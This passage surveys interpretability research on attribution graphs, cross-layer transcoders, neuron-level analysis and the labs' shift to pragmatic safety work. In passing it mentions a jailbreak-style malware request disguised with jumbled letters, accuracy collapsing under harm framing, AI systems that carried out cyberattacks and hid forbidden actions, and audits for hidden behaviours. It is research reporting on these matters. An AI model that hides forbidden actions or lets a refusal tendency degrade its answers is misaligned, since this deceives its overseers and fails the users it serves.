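One reason is reconstruction error. An error term connects to later features but has no connections from earlier ones, so nobody can trace it further back. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Haiku refused a request for password-stealing malware that was disguised with jumbled letters and random capitals. Nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, and the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal. The transcoder's training data probably included few prompts like this one.

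Features are also hard to label. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but found none. Each feature covered only some of the contexts, and features became more specific as the transcoder grew. Researchers therefore have to group features by hand, and mechanisms are hard to compare across prompts. The graphs also show only active features by default. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which it suppresses when it recognises a name. To explain why Haiku made up an answer, a researcher has to know why those features were inactive.

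The graphs partly predict the effects of interventions. Across pairs of features, influence in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the earlier feature. In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the original model and in its adjusted replacement. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 is perfect agreement), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. A graph is therefore more reliable for a feature's effects on the next few layers than for a long chain of steps.

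### Why a head attends where it does

Because the method freezes attention, its graphs show what information a head moved but not why the head attended to the position it came from. For example, an induction head can complete "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", but the graph of Haiku connects the earlier "Sally" directly to the output "Sally" and omits how the head found the first "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph showed that the model copied the letter B from the answer 1945, but not how it identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues say that in many such cases their graphs are "essentially useless".

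Features can help to explain attention too. If researchers write the states at two positions as sums of features, a head's attention score becomes a sum over pairs:

$$\text{score}_{ij} = \sum_{s,\,t} a_s\, a_t\; d_s\, W_{QK}\, d_t^{\top}$$

Here $s$ runs over the features at the query position, $t$ runs over those at the key position, and $d$ is the direction of each feature. A positive term increases attention to position $j$, and a negative term reduces it. The drawback is the number of terms. With 235 active features at each position, there are more than 55,000 pairs for a single head.

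In *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used pairs of this kind to explain a drop in Haiku's accuracy. Haiku answered all 129 of their two-choice questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance, when they added a statement that the user meant to do harm with the answer. The researchers traced the drop to pairs of a refusal feature at the query position and harm-detection features at the correct answer. These pairs reduced certain heads' attention to that answer. Inhibiting a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%.

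That is a large effect for one feature, and it concerns the kind of question the frozen graphs fail to answer. But the researchers present it as preliminary work on one behaviour. It shows that pairs of features can explain where a model attends, but not that searching tens of thousands of pairs will usually produce a clear answer.

### Shortcuts in the substitute

A cross-layer transcoder can reproduce every MLP output and still get the mechanism wrong. Suppose the first MLP block outputs $\text{ReLU}(x)$ and the second block reads and copies that output. A faithful substitute needs two features, one for each block, but a single feature that equals $\text{ReLU}(x)$ and writes to both layers gives the same outputs.

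Training favours the single joint feature because its penalty is smaller. If each output weight is 1 and tanh is still nearly a straight line, the two separate features have a total penalty of 2 units, while the joint feature has a penalty of about 1.41, because its output weights (1, 1) have length $\sqrt{2}$. But if we set the first block's output to zero, the real second block has nothing to copy and outputs zero, while the substitute still outputs $\text{ReLU}(x)$.

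Ameisen and colleagues recognised this risk and gave a possible example. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a path of seven steps, all through features for Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder merged these into features in layer 1, which makes the graph easier to read but omits an interaction. In the separate transcoders, the Copenhagen features also activated a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforced each other. If the original model does the same, the cross-layer graph is unfaithful.

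Their defence is that the transcoder must match the output of every layer on a wide range of text, not just the final answer, and that interventions can catch remaining mistakes. The toy example shows that the first safeguard is not enough, because the shortcut matches the output of both layers exactly. Separate transcoders for each layer can't learn this particular shortcut. Hanna and Ameisen used them for Qwen-3, so their planning results don't depend on how a cross-layer transcoder divides the computation between layers.

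A newer training method improves the reconstruction. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the penalty with a fixed total of 360 active features per token, an average of ten for each of the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B-Base. The transcoder ranks the features of all layers together and keeps the strongest, so it can use more features in layers that are hard to reconstruct. The table compares this method with the older design and with a version that must use exactly ten features in every layer. Unused features are those that had stopped activating.

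| Transcoder | Active features per token | Variance left unexplained | Unused features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty with JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 41.2% |
| Ten features in every layer | 360 | 27.64% | 3.0% |
| Shared budget (Cross-Layer TopK) | 360 | 27.07% | 3.2% |

Most of the gain over the older design came from fixing the number of active features. Sharing that budget across layers added little on average. More than a quarter of the variance was still unexplained.

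Zhuo and colleagues also report higher replacement scores and higher completeness scores, which give partial credit for explaining the inputs of important nodes. Both scores are higher when graphs run through features instead of error terms, but they don't test whether the features work the way the model does. The shortcut in the toy example leaves no error, so it would get a perfect score.

The budget may even encourage such shortcuts, because a feature that writes to thirty layers counts the same as a feature that writes to one. The trained transcoder used 13.8 features in layer 3, which is easy to reconstruct, but only 0.9 in the last layer. Zhuo and colleagues connect this to Lange and colleagues' observation that early features can write to all later layers with little extra penalty. Interventions are needed to test whether these early features follow the model's real steps.

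### The model's own neurons

Another way to avoid unfaithful substitutes is to build the same kind of graph with the model's own neurons as nodes, as Ameisen and colleagues noted. This would remove reconstruction error and any shortcut the transcoder learned, though frozen attention would remain a problem. But in their tests, neurons were clearly harder to interpret than the features of either kind of transcoder.

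In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that researchers gave up on neurons too early and misread the classic evidence for superposition. In this account, a neuron usually starts with one function and gains related ones. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which no longer contains "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think they were unrelated.

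Neurons in many current models can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate pole. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata calls these figures a rough pointer, because they depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two results are not directly comparable, because the models and the tools have both changed since then.

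Shone and Dunlap (2026) offer separate support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, on Anthropic's alignment blog. They looked at both the texts that activate a neuron and what the neuron adds to the hidden state, which they read with the Jacobian lens. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B promotes "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention the name. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Most facts still depended on many neurons, but these generally represented related concepts.

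The number of neurons a graph would need matters. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this on a Qwen model that activates only some of its MLP units, called experts, for each token. Keeping only the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts raised the model's prediction loss by 2.9%. That is a small share of the neurons, but the transcoder for Haiku used 235 features for all layers together.

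The share of neurons needed per token also varies between models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons needed rose about twentyfold because larger models have many more of them. A neuron may be easy to describe on its own and still belong to a graph too large to follow. This result is an argument against reading whole models neuron by neuron, but it doesn't refute Cammarata's claim about what single neurons do.

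### Whether to aim for full reverse-engineering

Two of the main laboratories have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Nanda, Engels and colleagues on 1 December 2025, announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well. The team now measures progress on proxy tasks, tests that stand in for the real goal. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda also stressed working on the safety problems of today's models. The team urged other researchers who share its goals to do the same.

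Anthropic, which had developed the cross-layer graphs, announced a similar shift on 3 December 2026. Jack Lindsey, who led the Dallas study, described the team's earlier aim as fully understanding how models work by breaking them into interpretable parts. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may reveal less. Another is that AI systems have carried out real cyberattacks and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out what led to this behaviour. They may only need to establish what a model represented when it acted, a much smaller task than mapping every step of its computation.

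Cammarata draws the opposite conclusion about the field's prospects. If neurons are already legible, researchers can study the network directly and use AI agents to test explanations on a large scale. The argument has attracted commercial interest. OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

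Critics outside the laboratories want harder tests. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Goodfire used and proposes trying gibberish, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. Under the suggested standard, an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. An attribution graph fell short of this standard on the disguised malware request, for example, because a reader can make out the request but the graph could not trace the refusal to it.

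Practical tests of neurons have given mixed results. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons without additional training and used them to detect harmful text. This generally worked better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons worked about as well as trained methods for steering a model's behaviour, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in finetuned models.
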